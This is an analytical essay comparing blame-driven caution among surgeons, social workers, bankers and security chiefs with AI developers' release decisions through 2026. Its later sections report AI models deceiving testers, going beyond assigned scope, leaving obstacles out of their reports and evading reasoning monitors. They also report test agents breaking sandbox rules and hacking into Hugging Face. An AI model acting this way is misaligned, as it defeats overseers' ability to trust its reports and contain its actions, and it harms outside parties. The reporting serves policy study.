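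According to NEJM Clinician, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had PCI in 2010, compared with 42.7% in other states. The gap was widest for patients with the type of heart attack that most urgently needs PCI, in which an artery is usually completely blocked.

States that publish death rates may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Massachusetts provides a better test because its reporting began partway through the study. Before then, 40.6% of its heart attack patients were treated with PCI, close to the 41.8% in non-reporting states. Afterwards, the rate rose only to 41.1% in Massachusetts, compared with 45.6% in non-reporting states.

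MDedge's *Use of PCI for MI Drops With Public Reporting of Patient Outcomes* notes that the reporting states did not have more deaths. Doctors may have been skipping procedures that wouldn't have helped, in which case publishing the results made them more sensible rather than too cautious. The study could also have missed a real harm. If going without PCI raised a patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points, and 5% of patients went without it because of reporting, the overall death rate would rise by only 0.25 percentage points. Mauro Moscucci, who wrote an editorial on the study, suggested in MDedge that hospitals in reporting states may also have recorded their patients' illnesses more thoroughly, which would cause risk adjustment to hide some of the harm.

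Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, supported publishing results but warned in Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012) that doing it badly could create "incentives to deny care to the sickest patients". The clearest example is patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. Many of them die whatever the doctor does. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory* cites two studies in which these patients were less likely to have PCI in states that published results.

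New York stopped counting these patients in its published death rates in 2006. McCabe and colleagues (2016) found that PCI for them then increased faster there than in comparison states, but remained less common in New York. This is some of the best evidence that doctors had been protecting their records, because the reporting rule had changed while the patients' needs had not.

### Doctors who can be sued

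Doctors in the United States also worry about lawsuits. In May 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties where lawsuits are common, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. *Defensive medicine comes at a high cost to doctors* explains that this can mean adding care, such as an unnecessary scan, referring the patient to someone else, or refusing to treat them. In the three years before the survey, 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems.

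Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found a much smaller effect. Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital. Their spouses and children can, and so can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Comparing these groups directly would be misleading, because soldiers tend to be healthier and may choose where they are treated. Frakes and Gruber therefore studied what happened when the military closed a base hospital. Soldiers who had to use civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, while their families, who also had to switch, already had it. If soldiers' treatment changed more than their families' did, the right to sue was a likely reason.

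Frakes and Gruber (2019) found "suggestive" evidence that doctors at military hospitals spent 5% less on hospital care for patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to the patients. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they add that much of the difference seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests. Kessler and McClellan (1996) had found an effect of similar size in civilian hospitals. When states limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on older heart patients fell by 5% to 9% without noticeably worse results.

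#### Why the survey and the experiment differ

The survey's 93% is the share of doctors who ever practised defensively, while the military study's 5% measures how much their caution cost. If 93% of doctors each added defensive care worth 5% of their usual spending, total spending would rise by about 4.7%, so both results could be right. The same distinction between how many doctors change their behaviour and how much they change it applies to report cards. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to take very sick patients, although the average bypass patient became only 4% to 5% less sick.

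Studdert and colleagues also chose an extreme setting. According to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, several insurers had recently left Pennsylvania and the rest had raised premiums dramatically. Neurosurgeons frightened by such a crisis probably practice more defensively than the average military doctor.

Doctors may exaggerate how much malpractice suits affect their work. Many wanted laws to limit the suits, and a survey gave them a chance to show how much harm the suits did. They may also blame lawsuits for scans they would have ordered anyway, out of habit or because a patient asked. Some of the same researchers later checked what Pennsylvania's specialists had actually done, and found that only a small share of those in high-risk fields had cut back on risky work during the malpractice crisis, about the same share as before it (Mello and colleagues, 2007).

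The military study probably has the opposite problem and underestimates the fear of blame. Doctors who are immune from lawsuits can still lose a promotion or face an inquiry, and they may have learned defensive habits in training. They also treat soldiers and families in the same hospital, and may not consider which patients can sue. Few doctors face personal ruin from a lawsuit, because civilian doctors' insurers pay most damages and relatives who sue over treatment in a military hospital sue the government.

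Fear of lawsuits can also lead doctors to treat less. Currie and MacLeod (2008) found that caesarean births became more common when states capped damages for pain and suffering, which suggests that some doctors had been avoiding the operation for fear of being sued. For an AI developer, running another round of tests is like ordering an extra scan, and withholding a model is like avoiding an operation. If release officers behave like these doctors, many will admit to some defensive decisions, but those decisions may change the developer's releases only slightly.

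### Child protection after Baby P

Social workers in England face a similar choice between two errors. If they leave a child with a dangerous family, the child may be killed. If they take a child away needlessly, they harm the child and the family, but reporters seldom hear about it.

Peter Connelly, whom the press called Baby P, died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, aged 17 months. He had been injured over months of abuse, during which social workers, doctors and police saw him many times. When the trial over his death ended in November 2008, *The Sun* named members of staff and gathered more than a million signatures on a petition to dismiss them. Ed Balls, the minister for children, announced on live television that he was removing Sharon Shoesmith, who ran Haringey's children's services. The council then dismissed Shoesmith, Peter's social worker and the social worker's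 manager. In 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that Balls and the council had treated Shoesmith unlawfully, because neither had given her a fair chance to respond.

Councils across the country reacted. A council that believes a child is suffering serious harm at home can apply to a family court for a care order, which lets the council decide where the child lives. Guy, Blessington and Green (2012) counted these applications in *Three weeks in November... three years on*, a study for Cafcass, the agency that represents children in family courts.

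| Year from April | Care applications | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 6,323 | |
| 2008–09 | 6,488 | +2.6% |
| 2009–10 | 8,832 | +36.1% |
| 2010–11 | 9,204 | +4.2% |
| 2011–12 | 10,218 | +11.0% |

The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than the death itself. Irwin Mitchell's *Care proceedings and the Baby P effect* reports that applications rose only after the trial, 15 months after Peter died. CYP Now's *"Baby P effect" leads to independent guardian delays* records an increase from 590 applications in November 2008 to 714 in December.

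These counts can't prove that fear of blame caused the whole rise. The financial crisis arrived at the same time, and Carson (2009) reports uncertainty about whether the recession was also breaking up families. New rules in April 2008 required councils to prepare their cases more thoroughly, which probably kept applications low for much of that year, so some of the later rise may have been a recovery. Councils also differed widely, even though the press coverage was national. By 2013, applications had risen in 139 councils and fallen in 13, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* (2013).

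#### Whether the extra applications were justified

Cafcass asked its children's guardians about applications from three weeks in November 2008 and the same weeks in 2011. These guardians are experienced social workers who represent the child in court.

| Guardians' opinion of the timing | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Too late | 43.9% | 28.8% |
| Too early | 2.4% | 4.1% |

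In 2011 the guardians also saw no realistic alternative to going to court in 85.4% of cases. These answers allow a rough test of over-caution. The increase in applications over the previous four years made up about 38% of the 2011–12 total. Even if every application that guardians considered too early was part of that increase, only about 11% of the increase would have been premature. If every case with a realistic alternative was part of it, about 38% of the increase might have been avoidable. Either way, the guardians thought most of the increase was justified.

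On this view, social workers had been too slow to act before the scandal, and fear of blame brought them closer to the right threshold. Fear of blame could also improve decisions at an AI developer whose officers had been too willing to release, because the effect of more blame depends on how strict people already are.

However, the guardians are social workers too, and the publicity may have made them stricter in the same way. They also saw only the cases that councils took to court, so they couldn't compare those families with similar ones that councils had left alone. Only about a fifth of the guardians contacted in 2009 replied about the 2008 cases, though 82% replied to the later survey. Cafcass also had an interest in the answer, and its chief executive had publicly presented the rise as evidence that councils were protecting more children.

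Some of Cafcass's own evidence suggests that fear played a part. When Guy and colleagues asked guardians to explain the increase in their own words, 48% of those who answered mentioned Peter's case, and several described social workers as more averse to risk. Applications were still breaking records in 2015, when Solicitors Journal's *The rising demand of care applications* reported that pressure from inspectors was also leading to risk-averse decisions. Social workers may have acted partly out of fear and still been right about particular children.

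Even justified applications made other children wait longer. Courts usually waited 12 to 14 weeks for reports on a child's interests, but The Independent's *Baby Peter case triggers massive rise in workload for care workers* quotes a trade union's claim that some areas were waiting 20 weeks or more. The union blamed the extra cases and social workers' resignations. Similarly, if a developer sent every model for more testing, a dangerous one could wait longer for scrutiny because harmless ones were ahead of it.

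### Bankers under the Senior Managers Regime

After the financial crisis of 2008, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The government responded in 2016 with the Senior Managers Regime. Each bank must give regulators a written statement of what every senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can fine or ban managers for something that goes wrong in their area, but only if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. These rules are the closest equivalent in any other industry to having a responsible officer for AI releases.

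The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports a survey of the banks and insurers that the authority supervises, along with the authority's own records. Banks say the regime works, but the records are less conclusive than the survey answers.

| What people said | What the records show |
|---|---|
| 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought behaviour had improved | Firms reported only 16 breaches of conduct rules by senior managers in about four and a half years, across some 7,850 posts |
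| Firms said they considered managers' duties when setting pay | Nearly 400 incidents led firms to cut someone's pay between 2014 and 2018, but there is no clear sign that the regime added to these cuts |
| About 70% of the authority's supervisors said the regime helped them hold people to account | The authority had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, mostly under older rules |
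| Most firms said they could still recruit the people they needed | No figures exist on how many candidates the regime put off |

The small number of reported breaches could mean that managers behave well, or that firms don't like reporting them. The authority admits that a regulator should be careful when interpreting answers from firms it regulates. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the sample covered less than a tenth of the firms under the regime. A separate survey of bank employees is more independent, but it also measures opinion. In 2019, 66% of those employees agreed that their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, up from 58% in 2016.

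None of these figures shows whether bankers turned down good loans or delayed useful products. The nearest evidence is again what managers say. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey by the industry's trade association, in which 60 senior managers at 25 banks reported being more cautious about risk. That caution may have been an improvement after the crisis. In interviews summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2024), some people described more careful decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who avoid risks or call a lawyer to protect themselves. German managers described similar habits without any such regime, so the rules may not be the cause.

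When the rules took effect, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported lawyers' accounts of bankers who turned down senior posts or played down their own importance. The authority found too little data to confirm or reject these accounts.

A later case closely resembles a release decision. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers were locked out. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It blamed him for not making sure that the supplier was ready, rather than for the failure itself. By that standard, a manager who had checked properly but been unlucky should not have been fined. But regulators examined his checks only after the launch had gone badly, and they have little reason to examine a manager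 who postpones a launch that would have gone well.

The government is now simplifying the regime. On 22 April 2026 regulators published a first set of changes, most of which took effect two days later. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government and regulators want to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The remaining changes need new legislation. They would remove from statute the rules that make firms certify less senior staff every year, according to A&O Shearman's *HMT response to consultation feedback on reforming the SMCR* (2026). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes faster decisions on senior appointments. These reforms mostly concern paperwork and delay, so they aren't evidence that naming senior managers made banks too cautious. The Prudential Regulation Authority still maintains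 that the regime has made banks safer.

### Security chiefs at Uber and SolarWinds

American authorities have taken legal action against two heads of computer security personally, with very different results. In 2016 hackers stole the records of 57 million Uber riders and drivers. Joseph Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan did not tell it about the new one. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

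The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, eventually dropped the other case. Russian government hackers had hidden malicious code in software from SolarWinds, a company whose customers included American government agencies. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of fraud for hiding known weaknesses from investors. A court threw out most of the case in July 2024, but Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) notes that some fraud claims against Brown survived. The two sides reached a provisional settlement in July 2025, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that this decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's view of any other case.

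Both men were accused over what they told investigators or investors, not simply for accepting a risk that turned out badly. An AI officer who released a model in good faith and reported its problems honestly would therefore be in a different position. The cases might still frighten officers, especially since Brown was a defendant for two years before his case ended with no finding against him.

That fear could make them write less down. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, people in the industry worried that the SEC would use honest internal reports of weaknesses as evidence, and that security chiefs would stop writing them. Nobody seems to have measured whether they did. Some of the bankers and mental health staff described keeping more records instead. Officers have a reason to document the care they took if they expect to be judged on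 it, but not if they expect investigators to search the documents for admissions.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was refusing also penalised? | Did anyone adjust for risk? | Could the person decline? | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgeons | Not in the published rates | Yes, imperfectly | Often | Measured: healthier patients, some better matching |
| Cardiologists | Not in the published rates | Yes, imperfectly | They could withhold the procedure | Measured: fewer procedures |
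| Doctors facing lawsuits | Yes, patients can sue over missing care | Courts consider the circumstances | Sometimes | Measured: about 5% more spending; avoidance mostly self-reported |
| English social workers | Rarely in public, though courts could reject an application | No | Councils couldn't; staff could resign | Measured: more applications, partly for other reasons |
| Senior bankers | Not by regulators, but lost business could cost them | Only by asking whether they took reasonable steps | They could refuse the post | Mostly self-reported: more care and some defensiveness |
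| Security chiefs | Not in these cases | No | They could refuse the post | None measured |

In this table, refusing means withholding an operation or other care, taking a child into care instead of leaving them at home, or turning down a business risk. Blame didn't always make people do less. Surgeons could turn a patient away without affecting their published death rates, and some did. Patients can sue doctors for missing a disease, so doctors ordered more tests. Social workers had seen colleagues lose their jobs for leaving a child at home, and they went to court more often. In each case people moved towards the choice that was easier to defend. A release officer whom the public blames only for harmful releases would therefore tend to delay or refuse, unless pressure from colleagues and investors is stronger.

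Adjusting for risk reduced the penalty for taking difficult cases but didn't remove it. New York could base its adjustments on records of thousands of similar operations, and surgeons still avoided some patients. AI developers have released far fewer models, and each new one can do things its predecessors couldn't. If a risky but valuable model causes harm, the officer who approved it therefore has no reliable average to compare the outcome with.

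People who couldn't decline a case found other ways to protect themselves, such as ordering a test or asking a court to decide. A release officer can do both and can also refuse outright, so fear of blame can affect the decision in more ways. Candidates can also decline the post, as some bankers reportedly did. If a developer attached severe personal penalties to the role, the most cautious candidates might be the first to turn it down, leaving the decisions to people who worry less about blame.

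## What AI release decisions so far show

No published study seems to have measured whether fear of blame makes an AI developer more cautious about releases. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study how a developer should release an AI model that could help hackers. The analysis includes the cost of delay, but outsiders can't observe that cost, so the researchers try a range of values. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) measures how much blame onlookers assign. In both of the conditions it compared, people blamed the developer more than the AI system, so developers do have reason to fear blame. The average ratings were 78 and 82 for the developer and 49 and 68 for the AI system.

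The evidence consists of individual cases in which a developer restricted or released a model and later explained why. The developer could choose which reasons to publish, and nobody can rerun the decision without the threat of blame.

### Four tests for blame-driven caution

A developer that fears blame and one that has good evidence of danger may both withhold a model. Four signs point towards blame:

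- The developer restricts models after bad publicity, without having learned anything new about the risk.
- It guards against harms that people would notice and trace back to it, more than against harms that are larger on average but harder to see.
- It lifts a restriction without new evidence or better safeguards.
- The person who decided privately thought that release was better.

The strongest sign that fear of blame drove a restriction is that the decision-maker privately preferred release, which comes close to the definition of a defensive decision. Finding such a preference usually takes a leaked message or a candid interview. The other signs can mislead. A rival's release can be a fair reason to lift a restriction, and a public accident provides new evidence about risk. Suppose that developers who fear blame restrict a model after such an accident 90% of the time, and that those who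 simply follow the evidence do so 80% of the time. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a developer feared blame should then raise that estimate to only 53% after seeing a restriction. Observers can learn more from how a developer handled a problem before anyone outside knew about it.

Conversely, a developer was probably too hasty if it loosened its rules after a competitor's success rather than after reassuring tests, if it gave more weight to benefits it could count than to harms it couldn't, or if the decision-makers privately wanted to wait.

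### GPT-2 and Google's chatbot

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research to explain the decision. Staff had been trying out the model for months and grew more worried as it improved. Some advised against releasing it before the American elections of November 2018. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled using the model in an airport to write fake news about Brexit, then sending samples to colleagues.

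Cameron also called the decision partly symbolic. The field habitually published everything, and OpenAI wanted to depart from that before models became so dangerous that the habit had to change. It also expected Google to publish similar work soon and wanted to influence the discussion first.

Fear of blame explains this decision poorly. AI researchers in 2019 expected one another to publish their models and seldom held anyone responsible for what other people did with them, so OpenAI would have attracted little criticism by releasing everything. Cameron said the staff knew that withholding the model would be unpopular, and critics did accuse the company of exaggerating the danger to promote its work. In the terms used for the release officer, b was probably larger than K.

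Publicity may still have influenced which harm OpenAI worried about. Another employee mentioned misinformation on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 elections. Shevlane points out that language models could also help automate surveillance of what people write, a risk OpenAI's announcement did not emphasise. But earlier models were already nearly as good at that, so GPT-2 would have added little to the danger.

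OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, and other researchers had already released a comparable model. Both were reasonable grounds for ending the restriction, but it is less clear whether the restriction had been necessary. OpenAI admitted when it announced the restriction that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

Google's reluctance to release a chatbot looks much more like fear of blame. By 2021 its engineers had built LaMDA, which could hold open-ended conversations, and some wanted the public to try it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had turned them down several times, at least once because the program didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to found a chatbot company. Shazeer later said that large companies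 faced "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun.

Executives themselves gave a similar reason. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had explained at a staff meeting why Google had no similar product on the market. He said Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose from wrong answers.

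Google changed course within weeks. It announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. According to The New York Times, the company had decided to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Bloomberg reported that staff reviewers had judged Bard unready and that Google's head of AI governance had overruled them. She replied that she had passed their concerns to a group of senior leaders, who decided to go ahead with a limited launch.

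ChatGPT's success showed that the public would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, which lowered the blame Google could expect, and that users would go elsewhere, which gave Google more to lose by refusing to release its own. That success provided little evidence about whether Google's model was safe. Google therefore fits two of the tests, since its executives worried about visible mistakes and relaxed their caution without much new evidence about the harm.

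Google may have waited for other reasons. A chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce clicks on its search advertisements. People also trust Google's answers, so its errors might do more harm than a start-up's. None of the executives is known to have privately favoured release while refusing it. Their fear of embarrassment was realistic, though. When an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

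### Dangers that developers could not rule out

Developers sometimes treat a model as dangerous because their tests can't show that it isn't. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for models with a "High" biological risk to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds, and on 1 September it formally put the model in that category.

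OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules then require safeguards even during development, and a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

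Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining why the company rewrote its policy, describes the same difficulty. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high. A laboratory trial with human participants gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Anthropic began using the stricter safeguards in May 2025 despite this uncertainty.

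This caution is probably warranted more often than it seems, because a strict but justified threshold can require a developer to hold back a model that is most likely harmless. The 2025 decisions did not follow a public disaster, and they guarded against rare, severe harms. Fear of blame should influence decisions about such harms less than decisions about small, embarrassing ones.

The Critical label has not kept models from the public for long. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model in the same category, to most paying ChatGPT users and to outside developers, at half the price of its predecessor. The company kept the protections it had built for Astra and suggested using Terra to copy invoices into accounting software. Excessive caution would therefore mainly harm people whose legitimate requests the protections block, such as security researchers, and outsiders can't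 easily count them.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary, states that Anthropic's policy did not require this, that the company considered the catastrophic risks low in every category the policy covered, and that it made a separate judgement about the model's cyber capabilities. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair flaws in important software, and later extended the programme to about 150 more.

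An executive who wanted only to avoid blame inside the company could have released Mythos Preview and pointed to the policy, which allowed it. But the public would not have accepted that excuse if criminals had then used the model to attack hospitals, so fear of public blame could also explain why Anthropic restricted it. Anthropic did so months before the scandals of that summer, which makes a real concern about risk more likely. Amodei complained that the company lost a commercial lead as a result, which suggests that he thought the restriction was worth a sacrifice, though he had good reason to present it that way.

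OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the middle of a scandal. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The head of safety systems explained the decision publicly, although under OpenAI's written rules the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision.

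OpenAI had new evidence but was also facing several inquiries, so the timing fits both explanations. Its decision to release Terra is more informative. OpenAI said Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to admit what it couldn't do. If the company had acted only out of fear of bad press, it might have held back every model from that generation. Instead, it seems to have judged the two models by the same qualities.

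On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to September's GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's safety report, which Thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about equally well on most tests of whether a model does what people intend. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

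OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly for poor reporting to users. Either GPT-6.2 was better than the shelved model in this respect, though worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI accepted a similar fault in November. Outsiders can't tell which without the shelved model's test results. Competition gave the company a motive to accept the fault. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

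### Releases that may have been rushed

The best-known reports of shortened testing also concern OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. An employee said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient.

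Neither report proves that OpenAI should have waited, because a week of good tests can be enough. But a company that sets a launch date before it has the results is not basing that date on the evidence.

OpenAI documented a clearer mistake of its own, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because it gave more weight to trial data showing that users liked the new version than to the testers' impressions. The updated model turned out to flatter people and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days and called the launch the wrong decision.

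Public blame of a named person came in August 2025, 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, when parents suing over their son's death accused Altman of rushing the model. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would add parental controls to ChatGPT. The company said it had already been working on such protections, but the timing is also consistent with a response to the publicity or to one identifiable victim. Blame may have improved this decision by prompting a safeguard that was overdue rather than excessive.

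Anthropic loosened its policy in a different way in February 2026, when it dropped its general pledge to pause. In its post about the new version, the company didn't mention the pledge. It gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous capability thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. As an example of the last, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND considered protection against the most capable governments' hackers "currently not possible".

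These reasons concern how much one company's caution can achieve, and none is evidence that the models had become safer. They are legitimate, because a pause does less good if rivals carry on, but a company that simply wanted to keep up could give the same reasons. Anthropic is unusually open about this conflict. Its policy lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt separately from the weaker ones it will adopt whatever others do. Its leaders have thus said publicly that they would prefer more caution than they are committing to, which is the preference the tests look for in people's private views. They attribute the gap to competition and politics rather than blame.

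### Incidents, inquiries and pauses since July 2026

The events of 2026 allow the closest look at how a developer behaves before and after the public learns of a problem. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The decisions that led to the break-in were about internal tests rather than releases, but they involved the same choice between stopping and continuing.

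| Date in 2026 | What became known | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 7 July | OpenAI staff noticed agents breaking the rules of their tests | Continued, then resumed after partial fixes |
| 10 to 16 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | OpenAI confirmed its models' role on 20 July and shut them down on 23 July |
| August | OpenAI published a report on its failures | Paused some frontier training |
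| 10 September | A Senate investigation opened | |
| September | Another OpenAI model briefly reached the internet | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in tests | Shelved its release |
| 1 October | New weaknesses found and repaired | Resumed training without internet access |
| 17 November | | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November | No new safety incident reported | Anthropic postponed training its next model and paused new frontier releases |

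The dates up to July come from *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). They show that OpenAI took 58 days to shut the models down after staff first saw them using the internet without permission. In late June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm, staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In September, after another case of unauthorised internet access, the company paused training of its most capable models.

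Fear of blame would produce this change, but so would learning, because by September OpenAI knew that a small breach of the rules could lead to a serious one. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers who saw unauthorised traffic in May didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Anthropic also looked harder at its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Its rival's scandal prompted the search, but also gave Anthropic good reason to expect similar problems in its own tests.

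OpenAI had new security evidence when it ended the September pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of using teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also cut off internet access during frontier training, and that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, announced three weeks later that they had found several more vulnerabilities. The pause therefore looks justified, and possibly too short.

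#### Who took the blame

Politicians mostly blamed OpenAI as a company. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Republican Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the behaviour. Senators from both parties separately questioned OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general also began inquiries, and Alabama's inquiry named Altman as well as the company.

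TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the CEO asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing. *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) does not single out an employee as responsible. No manager is publicly known to have lost a job for letting the tests continue.

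Three people who had pushed for more caution lost their jobs. By early October OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, the company suspected leaks to an outside safety researcher and denied firing the researchers "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The article also reports that the three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

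If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals had nothing to do with caution. But colleagues who believe the researchers may still conclude that objecting is riskier than going along. That would counteract any caution that comes from fear of public blame.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling the agents "rogue" helps OpenAI's defence by making the breach look like something no manager could have foreseen. They want investigators to start with the managers' decisions, such as resuming the tests on 7 July. Blaming "rogue" agents would be the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the machine would take the blame for the people.

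### Whether competition outweighs blame

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that competition matters more. A developer that pauses alone could lose years of work while its rivals carry on, and the world would be no safer. Investors add to the pressure. The researchers cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion worth of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs products to sell. The researchers think the chief executives may all believe they are moving too fast and still be unable to slow down.

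Google dropped its caution once a rival succeeded, and Anthropic weakened its pledge when other companies and governments didn't follow. OpenAI's longest known training pause of the autumn lasted 11 days. Even at the height of the inquiries, OpenAI released one model it had classified as Critical and prepared another.

Shazeer's remark about brand risk is the clearest statement of the view that fear of blame holds companies back, and Dean gave much the same explanation from inside Google. Both were describing Google, which has an unusually valuable reputation, so their explanation may fit younger developers less well. The evidence that blame restrained developers in 2026 is mainly the order of events, since critics such as Nguyen and colleagues argue that blame should restrain developers, not that it already does. After the public inquiries began, OpenAI paused training over the kind of breach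 it had let pass in May, and it gave up a major launch. By then it also had a reputation to protect, a large funding round to complete and a stock market listing to prepare.

Blame and competition may affect different decisions. Blame seems to have led OpenAI to monitor its tests more closely, add safeguards and accept short delays, much as doctors who fear lawsuits order extra scans. Competition seems to have kept those delays short. If so, a developer could be over-cautious about particular features or customers while still releasing its most capable models too early.

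Anthropic's pause in November may be a better test of these explanations, because the company said in advance that it would end the pause once its misuse filters improved, and outside testers can measure whether they have. If Anthropic resumes soon after a rival's launch without better filters, competition will be the more likely reason. If the filters improve greatly but the models stay restricted while the inquiries continue, fear of blame will be easier to suspect.

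## Ways to hold deciders to account without punishing bad luck

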